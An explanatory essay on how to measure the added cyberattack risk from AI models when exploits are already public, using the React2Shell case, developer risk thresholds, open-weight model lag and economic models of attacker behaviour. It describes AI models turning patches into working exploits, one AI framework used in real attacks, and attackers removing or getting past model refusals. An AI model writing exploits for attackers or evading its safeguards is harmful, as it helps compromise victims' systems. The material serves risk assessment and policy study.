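# Measuring what AI adds to cyberattack risk when exploits are already public

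## What is being compared, and the terms needed

Cyberattacks often begin with a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker can use to break its security. Once a vulnerability is public, much of what an attacker needs tends to appear online, including a description, the vendor's fix, and sometimes code that attacks the flaw. AI models can now write such code too. A claim that a model raises the risk of cyberattack is therefore a claim about its marginal risk, which is how much more harm attackers do with the model than they would have done with what was already available.

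React2Shell, a vulnerability in the React software that many websites run on, became public on December 3, 2025. It let an outsider with no password run code on a web server. One attacker might download an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw, from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Another might ask an AI model to write one. If both get into the same server, the question is what the model changed.

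How much time an AI model saves an attacker depends heavily on the day. On the evening of December 3, the first attacker had no useful public exploit to download. Baines, of the security firm VulnCheck, which reviews public exploits by hand, found in *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub* that the first wave was almost entirely useless, and AI-generated. Working code appeared on the afternoon of December 4. By December 5, according to Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025), the flaw's discoverer had also published code, and there was a module for Metasploit, a free toolkit that security testers and attackers use to run exploits. So a model that could write working code on the first evening would have given the second attacker most of a day's lead. Two days later, the same model would have saved very little time, at least on this part of the job. A model that could only write code as useless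 as those first exploits would have saved no time on either day.

### From discovery to attack

The vendor, an outside researcher or a criminal may be the first to find a flaw. If attackers use it before the vendor releases a patch (a repair), it is a zero-day, and there is usually no public exploit code to compare an AI model with.

A disclosed vulnerability normally gets a CVE, a public identifier such as CVE-2025-55182 for React2Shell. An authorised body, often the vendor, assigns the identifier, and the published record needs only a written description and at least one public reference, as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) explains in *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*. The US National Vulnerability Database lists all these records and adds severity scores and affected products to some of them. NIST, the standards agency that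 runs the database, used to aim to add these details to every record. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and it now adds them only to the records it ranks as priorities (NIST, 2026). An attacker can learn from a record that a flaw exists and roughly where it is. The record is not an exploit, though its references may lead to one.

The patch reveals more, because anyone can compare the software before and after the repair to see what changed. From this point the flaw is an N-day, a vulnerability that has been disclosed, usually with a patch, but that some systems still have. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and its installation on a given system. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, reports that for 18 fixes to the Firefox browser, the median gap was 19 days before the release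 that carried the fix to users. Firefox delivers fixes quickly, while medical devices and factory control systems often wait for scheduled maintenance windows.

Then comes code. A proof of concept (PoC) shows that someone can trigger the vulnerability, often just by making the program crash. A working exploit reliably gives an attacker something of use, such as control of the machine. The distance between the two is larger than it sounds. Xiao and colleagues gave several of Anthropic's models the Firefox patches and 21 Windows patches, and graded the results separately for crashes and for exploits:

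| Model | Firefox PoCs (of 18) | Firefox exploits | Windows PoCs (of 21) | Windows exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |

Anyone who counted only PoCs would have thought the two models close.

Official usage is looser than this. CISA defines a PoC as code that would allow exploitation when run. CERT/CC's scheme for deciding which flaws to fix first includes a measure called *Exploitation*, which has three states: no known exploitation or public PoC, public PoC, and active exploitation. The "public PoC" state covers Metasploit modules and any flaw with a well-known method of attack, even if nobody has published code for that flaw. A statement that a public PoC exists may therefore refer to a crash, a finished tool, or a general technique.

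Public exploit code is available in a few well-known places, which differ mostly in how much the code is checked. OffSec's *About The Exploit Database* describes Exploit-DB as an archive of exploits and proofs of concept (PoCs), gathered from direct submissions, mailing lists and other public sources. Metasploit offers ready-made modules and ranks them by reliability. Rapid7's *The Modules Page* gives the top rank to exploits that never crash the target and a rank near the bottom to those that succeed less than half the time on common platforms.

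GitHub does almost nothing to filter the exploits people post. By noon on December 10, a week after disclosure, VulnCheck had approved 128 React2Shell exploits from the site and rejected 127. Even the approved count overstates how many separate advantages an attacker gained. Baines describes a handful of original efforts followed by many clones, and some entries only scanned for the flaw or leaked data without taking control.

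The last stage is the attack. A vulnerability is exploited in the wild when someone has observed its use against real systems or decoys, outside tests. CISA lists such vulnerabilities in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog and requires reliable evidence for each entry. Failed attempts count as exploitation, including attempts on decoy machines, but scanning and publishing a PoC do not. CISA says a public PoC can make exploitation more likely but doesn't show that it has happened or will.

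React2Shell joined the list on December 5. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), a report by Japan's incident response centre, JPCERT/CC, describes what happened to a single compromised server. The first intruder installed software to mine cryptocurrency on the afternoon of December 5. Within about two days, several groups had put backdoors and other tools on the same machine, and more than 100 internet addresses had sent it requests that looked like attempts to exploit the flaw. The owner found out when a user reported that someone had defaced the website. The exploit did not include the miners or backdoors, which the attackers supplied themselves.

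Flaws missing from such lists may still be under attack. An earlier version of the CERT/CC guidance, also titled *Exploitation*, warns that public reporting is incomplete because most organisations don't investigate incidents fully enough to learn which flaw the attacker used. "None" means someone searched in sensible places and found nothing.

### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is the change in what a person or group can do when given AI assistance. Marginal risk is a quantity of harm:

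*marginal risk = expected harm with the AI assistance − expected harm in the baseline*

The baseline is the world without the AI assistance in question, and "expected" means averaged over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. People disagree about whether the baseline should include only public code and a search engine, or last year's AI models as well.

Uplift can be large while marginal risk is small, or the reverse. A novice who can exploit React2Shell only with a model's help has had a large uplift. But if a hundred other attackers are already targeting the same server, the extra harm may be close to zero. A skilled group that saves one day per exploit has had a smaller uplift, but the harm could be serious if that day falls within the patch gap of thousands of machines.

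This is why an impressive demonstration settles so little. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) describes how XBOW, a security company, combined three flaws in the Chrome browser, with AI assistance, into an exploit that could run code on Windows. It took six days. That is a remarkable result, and it tells us what experts with a model can do. How long would the same experts have needed without it? Would a weaker team have got anywhere? For uplift one needs those answers, and for marginal risk one also needs to know who would use such an exploit, against whom, and how many machines would still be open to it. (Google has fixed all three flaws.)

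Xiao and colleagues compare Mythos Preview's speed with historical cases. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after the relevant patch, and in a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in under an hour. The contrast is striking but rough, because the flaws and the years differ, and the date of an attack shows only that the exploit existed by then. They also conclude that a lone operator with no specialised expertise could now do this work. That may well be right, but no such operators took part in the study. The models worked alone, in a test environment that Anthropic's specialists had built.

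*AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) and *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) both covered Google's discovery of an AI system for turning patches into exploits. Use by real attackers is much stronger evidence of danger than a laboratory result, but it still doesn't show what those attackers would have done with their time without the AI system.

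A model can still add risk when an exploit is already public. React2Shell is close to the strongest case for the view that it adds nothing, but even there a model could have helped attackers on the first day. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* records exploitation attempts within hours of disclosure, so a model that wrote working code that evening would have been useful to some attackers. Later, half of the exploits on GitHub were still broken or misleading. An attacker who can't tell good code from bad might gain from a model that can, or from one that repairs a bad exploit or adapts a good one to a different target. Xiao and colleagues also point out that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection all take time and resources, and a model could help with any of these.

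The argument also has to be made separately for each vulnerability. Most flaws have no public exploit, and the free code for React2Shell doesn't work on them. Anyday Security's *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (2026) reports a test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run), received only the public advisory and the patch for hundreds of flaws in browsers and operating systems. It got at least a crash on more than 200. Of the flaws for which it built a working exploit, 80% had no public exploit, and the median cost was $25.42. Anyday has a product to promote, and the figure of 200 mixes crashes with exploits. Still, when a flaw has no public exploit, one can't argue that attackers could have downloaded it anyway. One might instead argue that skilled attackers would have written the exploit themselves, or already had.

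### Where the idea comes from

The phrase "marginal risk" entered the AI debate largely through a group of researchers centred on Stanford and Princeton. Their policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), called the marginal risk of open-weight models, relative to closed models or existing technology, the critical question. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, then turned the question into a procedure, which they adapted from the way security engineers analyse threats. It has six steps:

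1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Gather evidence of what open models add, given that risk and those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The six steps were aimed at a habit of skipping steps two to four. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, cites an MIT study as a cautionary tale because it measured the dangers of an open model without measuring what people could find by searching the web. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but can't by itself show an increase in risk.

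Kapoor and colleagues also applied the procedure to automated vulnerability detection and judged the marginal risk low. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded at it with open models, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. That judgment dates from early 2024 and is now outdated, but the procedure is still useful. It works as well for closed models, or any other AI assistance, as it does for open ones. As Kapoor and colleagues say, it doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks. It also produces a structured argument rather than a number.

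Estimating the added risk takes several steps, and their order matters. The first is to set the baseline, because every later quantity is a difference from it. The second is to model the attacker. An exploit has a fixed cost, which is the money or effort an attacker spends once to obtain a working one, and the effect of lowering that cost depends on how much the rest of the attack requires. The third step is to count the vulnerabilities that already have usable public exploits. For these, past releases of exploit code can be used to estimate the publication effect, which is the change in attacks on a vulnerability that the release caused. This is probably the nearest precedent for a model that writes exploits on request. Test results for the AI can then be compared with these estimates, and records of real attacks can be used to check whether the predicted change has occurred. The last step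 is to calculate the added risk, including the uncertainty from every earlier step.

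## Choosing what the AI is compared with

Suppose that a newly disclosed vulnerability has no public exploit, and that an attacker would need 100 hours to write one with a search engine, 20 with an existing open-weight model, and 15 with a newly released model. It is correct to say that the new model saves the attacker 85 hours compared with the search engine, and also correct to say that it saves five compared with the existing model.

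Four baselines cover most of the claims that people make:

| Baseline | What attackers have without the AI in question | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Search engines, public exploits and ordinary hacking tools | What does AI add to what people could already find? |
| Fixed date | The tools that existed at some past date, such as 2021 | How far has the danger moved since then? |
| Current tools | Everything available today, including open-weight models | What does this AI give an attacker who already uses the best alternative? |
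| One model removed | Today's world, minus the model whose release is up for decision | What changes if the developer releases it? |

The no-AI baseline is the easiest to test, because researchers can give one group a model and another group only a browser. But it's hard to keep AI out of the browser group. AI models wrote much of the first code posted for React2Shell, and an attacker who never opens a chatbot can still download it. Anyone who uses this baseline has to decide whether AI-written code on GitHub counts as a public exploit or as AI assistance.

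Comparing an AI with the internet as it stood on a fixed date can exaggerate what the AI adds. React2Shell became public only in December 2025, so a model that just supplied the Metasploit module for it would seem to add a great deal compared with what was online in 2021. It makes more sense to fix the kinds of tool in the comparison (search engines, exploit archives, Metasploit) and let their contents grow.

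For an unreleased model, the current-tools baseline and the one-model-removed baseline give much the same answer on the first day. They can differ later because the current-tools baseline covers what an attacker can use now, while the one-model-removed baseline is a world without the model, including the defenders who would have used it and the rivals about to release something similar. If a rival will release an equal model next month, the first model's release may matter for only a month. The baselines also differ for a model that is already out. Today's tools include that model, so comparing it with them would show no added risk, and measuring its effect requires removing it.

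### What the developers' thresholds are relative to

AI developers publish frameworks with thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The best-known comparison comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". This fixes the baseline at the year before ChatGPT came out.

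The phrase doesn't apply to cyberattacks. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" or by automating entire attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". It reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if it can, with no person involved, find flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for them, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

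Neither cyber threshold specifies a date or a comparison group. The nearest thing to a baseline is the word "existing", but OpenAI doesn't say when the bottlenecks have to exist. On one reading, a later model can't cross the threshold by removing a bottleneck that an earlier model already removed. OpenAI doesn't seem to read it that way. It first treated a model as High in February 2026 and strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch after that, according to its September announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026). In the same announcement, OpenAI applied the two Critical conditions, unchanged since 2025, to Astra, the first model to meet them. The wording may change soon, since OpenAI had already promised to revise the framework in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

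OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if it meets five criteria. One of these, "net new", requires that nobody could bring about the severe outcome "with existing tools and resources (e.g., available as of 2021)". The comparison covers the scale of the outcome, who causes it and what it costs them. So even if an exploit was already on the internet, an attack using it can count as new if AI makes the attack much cheaper or enables people to carry it out who couldn't before.

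OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, addresses public exploits more directly. The lowest of its three cyber tiers covers "assistance equivalent to publicly available resources", and one example is a request for publicly documented exploit information. The same tier covers material help with live operations that use known methods. A model could therefore do much more than a search engine and still be in the lowest tier. The next tier requires "substantial capability uplift to small organizations".

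Other developers are mostly no more specific. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the developers' industry body, sets out its members' cyber thresholds as of February 2026. Besides OpenAI's, they are:

| Company | Central wording | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" for a moderately skilled attacker | Public research and tools |
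| Anthropic | "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" for "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Not stated |
| Meta | "Automated end-to-end compromise of a best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment", and two other outcomes | Nothing, since the model either can do it or can't |
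| Microsoft (High level) | "meaningful uplift to a low-to-medium skilled actor's ability" to mount highly disruptive attacks | Not stated |

Only Amazon names a baseline, and it is unclear whether the "tools" in it include other companies' AI models. Google DeepMind's "additional expected harm" nearly defines marginal risk but doesn't specify what the harm is additional to. One of Meta's other outcomes includes a comparison with defenders, since it describes the automated exploitation of critical zero-days before defenders can find and patch them. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that words such as "significant" and "material" have no agreed meaning, so each company has to use its own judgement.

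Some frameworks also let rivals' releases affect what a developer must do. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and how well those companies protect them. Under a separate clause on marginal risk, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

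OpenAI decides how dangerous a model is without reference to rivals, but takes rivals into account when deciding how heavily to guard it. The last condition should stop OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the level of the least careful developer, but would still let it go down to just above that level. The condition about overall risk is a marginal test, so a series of small reductions in safeguards could each pass it.

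Anthropic also has such a provision, in the appendix "Commitments Related to Competitors" of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on July 8. Citations of the policy need a version number because Anthropic had already released four other versions between February and May. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

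### How a moving baseline hides accumulation

The current-tools and one-model-removed baselines both move. Each release becomes part of the world against which people judge the next one. Suppose that the risk starts at 100, in any unit, and that five releases each add 10% to whatever the last one left:

| Release | Risk afterwards | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
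| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 133 | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |

If each of five releases adds 10% to the risk that existed just before it, the total risk grows to 1.1^5, or about 1.61 times its starting level. If a developer has promised to hold back any release that adds more than 25%, the promise never takes effect when the baseline moves with each release, however many models come out, but it takes effect at the third release when the baseline is fixed at the start. To keep the total increase under 25% over five releases, each one could add only about 4.6%.

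This can happen even if every developer measures honestly. The Frontier Model Forum suggests comparing new models with a reference model to see whether they are a material change. That works if the reference stays the same for years, but if each new model is compared with the one before it, the results will follow the pattern in the third column of the table.

A moving baseline can also fail when models are released at the same time. If two developers release equally capable models on the same day, and each includes the other's model in its baseline, each can correctly report that its own release added almost no risk, because attackers would otherwise have used the other model. But if neither model had been released, none of the increase in risk would have occurred. Adding the two models' marginal risks therefore gives roughly zero, even though the two releases together increased risk.

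Even so, there is a good argument for the moving baseline. A developer can decide only whether to release its own model. If an equally capable model is already free to download, holding back another one does little to stop attackers and may deprive defenders of something useful. Using a fixed baseline means attributing every change since 2021 to the latest model, including changes unrelated to AI, such as better conventional hacking tools. A fixed baseline also becomes harder to measure every year, because researchers can't easily recruit volunteers in 2026 who have never used an AI model, or give them a search engine as it was in 2021.

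The fixed baseline better tracks the risk society faces. A hospital deciding how quickly to install patches needs to know how fast attackers can now turn a patch into an exploit, whichever release made that possible. Knowing that the latest model added only 10% wouldn't tell it that. A fixed baseline also keeps the standard from loosening when a competitor releases a model carelessly.

These arguments concern different decisions, so they don't really conflict. The one-model-removed baseline is right for deciding on a single release. It is close to useless for setting a limit on total risk or planning defences, which require a fixed baseline. A developer can publish figures for both baselines. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes Anthropic's periodic risk reports as an attempt at something similar. The reports should be candid about a model that poses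 serious absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

### How far open-weight models trail

The current-tools baseline depends mostly on the best open-weight model, since an attacker can run it privately and nobody can withdraw it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released its first public estimate of how far such models trail the leading closed ones, whose parameters are private. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months. AISI's earlier internal tests, on open-weight models from January to September 2025, had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

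AISI measured how far an open model trailed closed ones by finding the closed model that performed about as well and counting the months between their release dates. It used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws or taking programs apart to see how they work. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those suited to someone with more than ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well at every level as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier.

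The other kind of test was the cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish on its own. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, nearly seven months earlier. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and hadn't been among the leaders at its release.

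AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and can't always tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for a step or because it loses track of a long plan. The true lag could be a little shorter than measured, since AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used a different method and also found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. CAISI used item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates task difficulty and model ability together and puts them on one scale. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to about 91%. Two institutes using largely different tasks arrived at four months,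 so that estimate looks fairly solid. The seven-month estimate rests mainly on results from the cyber ranges.

A lag in months can hide a large gap in ability. CAISI also ran the models on ExploitBench, which gives a model a flaw in the engine that runs code in Chrome and the patch for that flaw, then scores how powerful an exploit the model builds. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. The two closed models dated from April and showed some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded. AISI warned that its lag figure doesn't predict whether open models will make the same jump. If the lag had held, an open-weight model as good as those two would have appeared between August and November 2026.

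Both closed and open models have new results since July. In September OpenAI reported a perfect score for Astra on ExploitBench. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a newer set of problems, on which Astra also did much better than its predecessor. GLM-5.3, an open model, built the cheap exploits in Anyday's test. These results don't give a new figure for the lag, because the two companies used different tasks.

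### What the lag does to claims about closed models

If a closed model makes an attack possible for the first time, and an open-weight model will do the same five months later, the closed release adds roughly five months' worth of harm. Shortening the lag from eight months to five and a half, the midpoints of AISI's two ranges, would cut the estimated added harm by about 31%. This assumes that the monthly harm is steady and that the closed release doesn't speed up the open one, and either assumption could easily be wrong.

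A shorter lag therefore makes each closed model look safer against a moving baseline, even though the world becomes more dangerous when measured against a fixed one. A closed developer could truthfully report a smaller marginal risk in the same year that attackers gained the most. The lag is also the time defenders have to prepare, which OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, calls a "defender's window". AISI's figures suggest that this window is a few months long and has been getting shorter.

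Safeguards also complicate the comparison. CAISI switched off system-level safeguards, which work outside the model itself, when it measured the ability of GPT-5.5 and the strongest Claude models. An attacker with an ordinary account faces those safeguards. In a separate test of GLM-5.2 as its developer supplies it, the model refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove its refusals. An older open model may therefore be more useful in practice, and a closed model with strong safeguards may add less to an attacker's options than its score suggests. How much less depends on how often attackers get past the safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get around them.

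Price also matters. At list prices, a full run on an AISI range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. DeepSeek's model got less far on the ranges but matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, it cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. If two models have equal scores, the cheaper one can therefore be much more useful to an attacker with little money and many targets.

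### What a claim has to specify

Besides the baseline, a claim about what an AI model adds needs five details, and changing any one of them can change the answer:

- The attacker's skill. The Frontier Model Forum notes that most thresholds concern beginners and generally leave out skilled, well-funded groups, who may be able to do the most harm.
- The budget, in money, time and tokens, including how many attempts the attacker gets.
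- The target. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there says little about a well-guarded company. "Hardened" and "best practice" don't have agreed definitions either.
- The date of the test and, for a fixed baseline, the date to which it refers. For a particular vulnerability, one also needs to know how many days have passed since disclosure.
- Whether the safeguards were on or off, both for the model and for any AI in the baseline.

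A claim that meets these requirements is more specific than "AI can now hack companies", so someone can check it. For example, it could say that in July 2026, a person with two years' security experience and $100 to spend could get further into an undefended test network using closed model X with its safeguards off than using the best open-weight model available that month.

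## Modelling how cheaper exploits change the number of attacks

Estimating how many attacks a cheaper exploit adds requires knowing when an attack is worth the money. Suppose an exploit could never earn more than $800. If an AI model cuts its cost from $100,000 to $5,000, still nobody will pay for it, and the number of attacks stays the same. A much smaller cut, from $1,000 to $700, would bring in new attackers because the exploit could then earn more than it costs.

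### What an exploit has to earn

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, built a simple model of this decision. An attacker pays once to write or buy an exploit, then pays a small amount for each attempt to use it, and picks targets at random. A fraction n of machines have the vulnerability, and a fraction θ of owners have patched it correctly, so an attempt succeeds with probability n(1 − θ). If each success is worth ρ dollars, an attacker who makes k attempts can expect

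*profit = ρkn(1 − θ) − C₀ − ck*

where C₀ is the fixed cost of the exploit and c is the cost of one attempt.

Each attempt has the same expected return. If one is worth making, they all are, so an attacker who starts will carry on to the limit of their capacity, which is κ attempts. The attacker therefore goes ahead if

*C₀ < κ[ρn(1 − θ) − c]*

The right-hand side is the most that the exploit can be worth to this attacker. (The paper prints ρ outside the bracket, which doesn't follow from the profit formula.)

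Attackers differ in what they would have to pay. A few are skilled programmers, and many can only run other people's code. Let F(x) be the share of attackers who can get a working exploit for less than x dollars. If there are N attackers and a share m of them know about the vulnerability, then

*attacks = N · m · κ · F(κ[ρn(1 − θ) − c])*

Publishing an exploit raises m, because more attackers hear about the flaw, and raises F, because more of them can get the code cheaply. An AI model affects the same two terms. It can point attackers to flaws they hadn't heard of, and it can write code for people who couldn't write it themselves. Patching affects θ. As owners install the fix, fewer targets remain and the exploit is worth less. (The release of a patch also raises m and F, since attackers can study it, while θ rises only as fast as people install it.)

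Publication and AI affect the same terms in the model, so their effects overlap. AI can't increase the number of people able to attack by helping someone who has already downloaded a working exploit.

### A worked example

These numbers are invented:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Attackers | 1,000 |
| m | Share who know about the vulnerability | 0.5 |
| κ | Attempts that each attacker can make | 1,000 |
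| ρ | Value of one success | $50 |
| n(1 − θ) | Share of targets still vulnerable | 2% |
| c | Cost of one attempt | $0.20 |

An average attempt brings in $50 × 0.02 = $1 and costs $0.20, which leaves $0.80. Over 1,000 attempts that comes to $800, so anyone who can get the exploit for less than $800 will attack. Of the 500 attackers who know about the flaw, the number who can do so depends on what is available:

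| What attackers have | Share who can get an exploit for under $800 | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No public code, no AI | 2% | 10,000 |
| AI alone | 30% | 150,000 |
| Public code alone | 60% | 300,000 |
| Public code and AI | 65% | 325,000 |

The AI adds 140,000 attacks if no exploit is public and 25,000 if one is. The AI is equally capable in both cases, but public code reduces the number of attacks it adds by about 82%. The 25,000 attacks come from 25 people, who can't use the public code without help, perhaps because it is broken or written for a different target.

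Patching changes these results quickly. If owners fix half of the vulnerable machines, the vulnerable share drops to 1% and the exploit is worth $300. At 0.4%, an attempt earns only what it costs, so a free exploit isn't worth using, and an AI that only writes exploits adds nothing.

An AI that helps with the rest of the attack could add far more attacks than the 25,000 added by AI-written exploits. If such an AI let each attacker make 10,000 attempts, the exploit would be worth $8,000, and the 60% of informed attackers who already had public code would make 3 million attempts in total, up from 300,000.

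Arora and colleagues left competition between attackers out of their formula, though they noted that a machine is worth less to an attacker when someone else already controls it. Competition matters most when the exploit is public. Suppose there are 150,000 possible targets, 3,000 of them are vulnerable, and attempts fall on them at random. Without a public exploit, the AI raises the number of machines broken into from about 193 to about 1,896. With a public exploit, it raises the number from about 2,594 to about 2,656, because most of the extra attempts hit machines that someone has already taken. Public code therefore removes about 96% of the AI's effect when the effect is measured in machines instead of attempts.

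The formula can't show how publication affects attacks overall, because owners also learn of the publication and take precautions. Arora and colleagues acknowledged this and examined records of attacks on decoy machines.

### Attackers who already have an exploit that works

The attackers in this model consider one vulnerability at a time, as if they had no other way to make money. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) instead start with an attacker who already has a working exploit. They call such attackers "work-averse" because they won't adopt a new exploit while the old one still brings in enough money.

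In the example above, suppose the attacker already has an exploit that works on 1.5% of targets and earns $550. A new one would work on those targets and a few more, 2% in all, and earn $800. It is worth at most $250 to this attacker, compared with $800 to someone starting from nothing. A new exploit that worked on exactly the same machines as the old one would be worth nothing, even if an AI wrote it for free. Patching makes the old exploit less useful over time, until a new one is worth its cost.

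Allodi and colleagues derive a formula for how long the attacker waits before adding the new exploit:

*T = (1/δ) · ln[C/r − A · δ/(λ + δ)]*

C is the cost of the new exploit and r is the revenue from one machine, so C/r is the number of machines it takes to pay for the exploit. A is the number of machines that the new exploit can reach and the old one can't. λ is the speed of patching, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. The formula applies when the bracket is at least 1. The wait is longer if the new exploit costs more and shorter if it reaches more new machines. For two flaws in the same version of a program, A is zero, because everyone who runs that version has both. So Allodi and colleagues predicted that mass attackers would use only one exploit per software version.

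They tested this with records from the security company Symantec, whose software logged attacks on more than a million computers for up to three years each. They took pairs of attacks on the same machine and checked whether the second used the same vulnerability as the first. It usually did, in every category of software. The next attack became more likely to use a new vulnerability than the old one only after about 800 days. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit.

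The prediction of one exploit per version fit browser plugins well, but the results for server software were unclear. It failed for Internet Explorer, where attackers used two flaws in version 7. Allodi and colleagues looked up the public code for these flaws and found that one exploit was essentially the other rearranged, with different variable names, so the second had taken almost no work to make. Both exploits were unreliable, so the second presumably also gave attackers another chance at machines where the first had failed. Without this pair, the results matched the prediction.

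This exception may be the best guide to a world with AI-written exploits. As C falls towards zero in the formula, the reason to wait disappears. Allodi and colleagues note that the attacker then becomes the "all-powerful" one that security standards usually assume, who will eventually use any vulnerability. Their evidence is a good reason to think that mass attackers had little use for more exploits at 2010 prices, but we can infer much less from it about what they would do if exploits were nearly free.

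The fullest regression also explains only about 13% of the variation in how many machines were attacked, and under 2% without details of the victims, such as their country and how often they were attacked. The same pattern could have arisen because only a few people could write reliable exploits and they had no time to write more. Allodi and colleagues think this explanation is less likely, since many sellers compete in underground markets, but they couldn't rule it out.

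AI's effect on the number of attacks depends largely on which explanation is right. If attackers were content with the exploits they had, cheaper ones would change little, but if they had too few people to write exploits, AI would remove that shortage. Neither explanation covers a spy agency that wants to get into one particular network, because it chooses the exploit to fit the target. The Symantec data are almost entirely about mass attacks.

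### How few vulnerabilities draw most attacks

If attackers stay with what works, a few vulnerabilities should account for most attacks. Allodi, in *The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation*, checked this with Symantec's records of 75.7 million attacks on 374 vulnerabilities between July 2009 and December 2012:

| Software | Vulnerabilities attacked | Share of attacks on the top 5% | Share on the top 10% |
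|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 87 | 91.3% | 96.5% |
| Office and similar programs | 146 | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| Browsers | 55 | 68.2% | 91.3% |
| Plugins | 86 | 24% | 31% |

Plugins such as Java and Flash are the exception. Allodi suggests that people rarely updated software that ran in the background, which kept many old exploits working at once. Attacks on Java flaws disclosed from 2010 onwards were again concentrated on a few of them.

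Allodi also plotted attacks over time for two programs, and different exploits seemed to dominate at different times. In Apple's QuickTime player, use of a second exploit rose sharply only after use of the first had fallen sharply. In Internet Explorer, use of three exploits rose and fell in alternation, with one usually at least ten times as common as the rest. Two programs are a small sample, but the pattern is what we would expect if new exploits mostly replace old ones.

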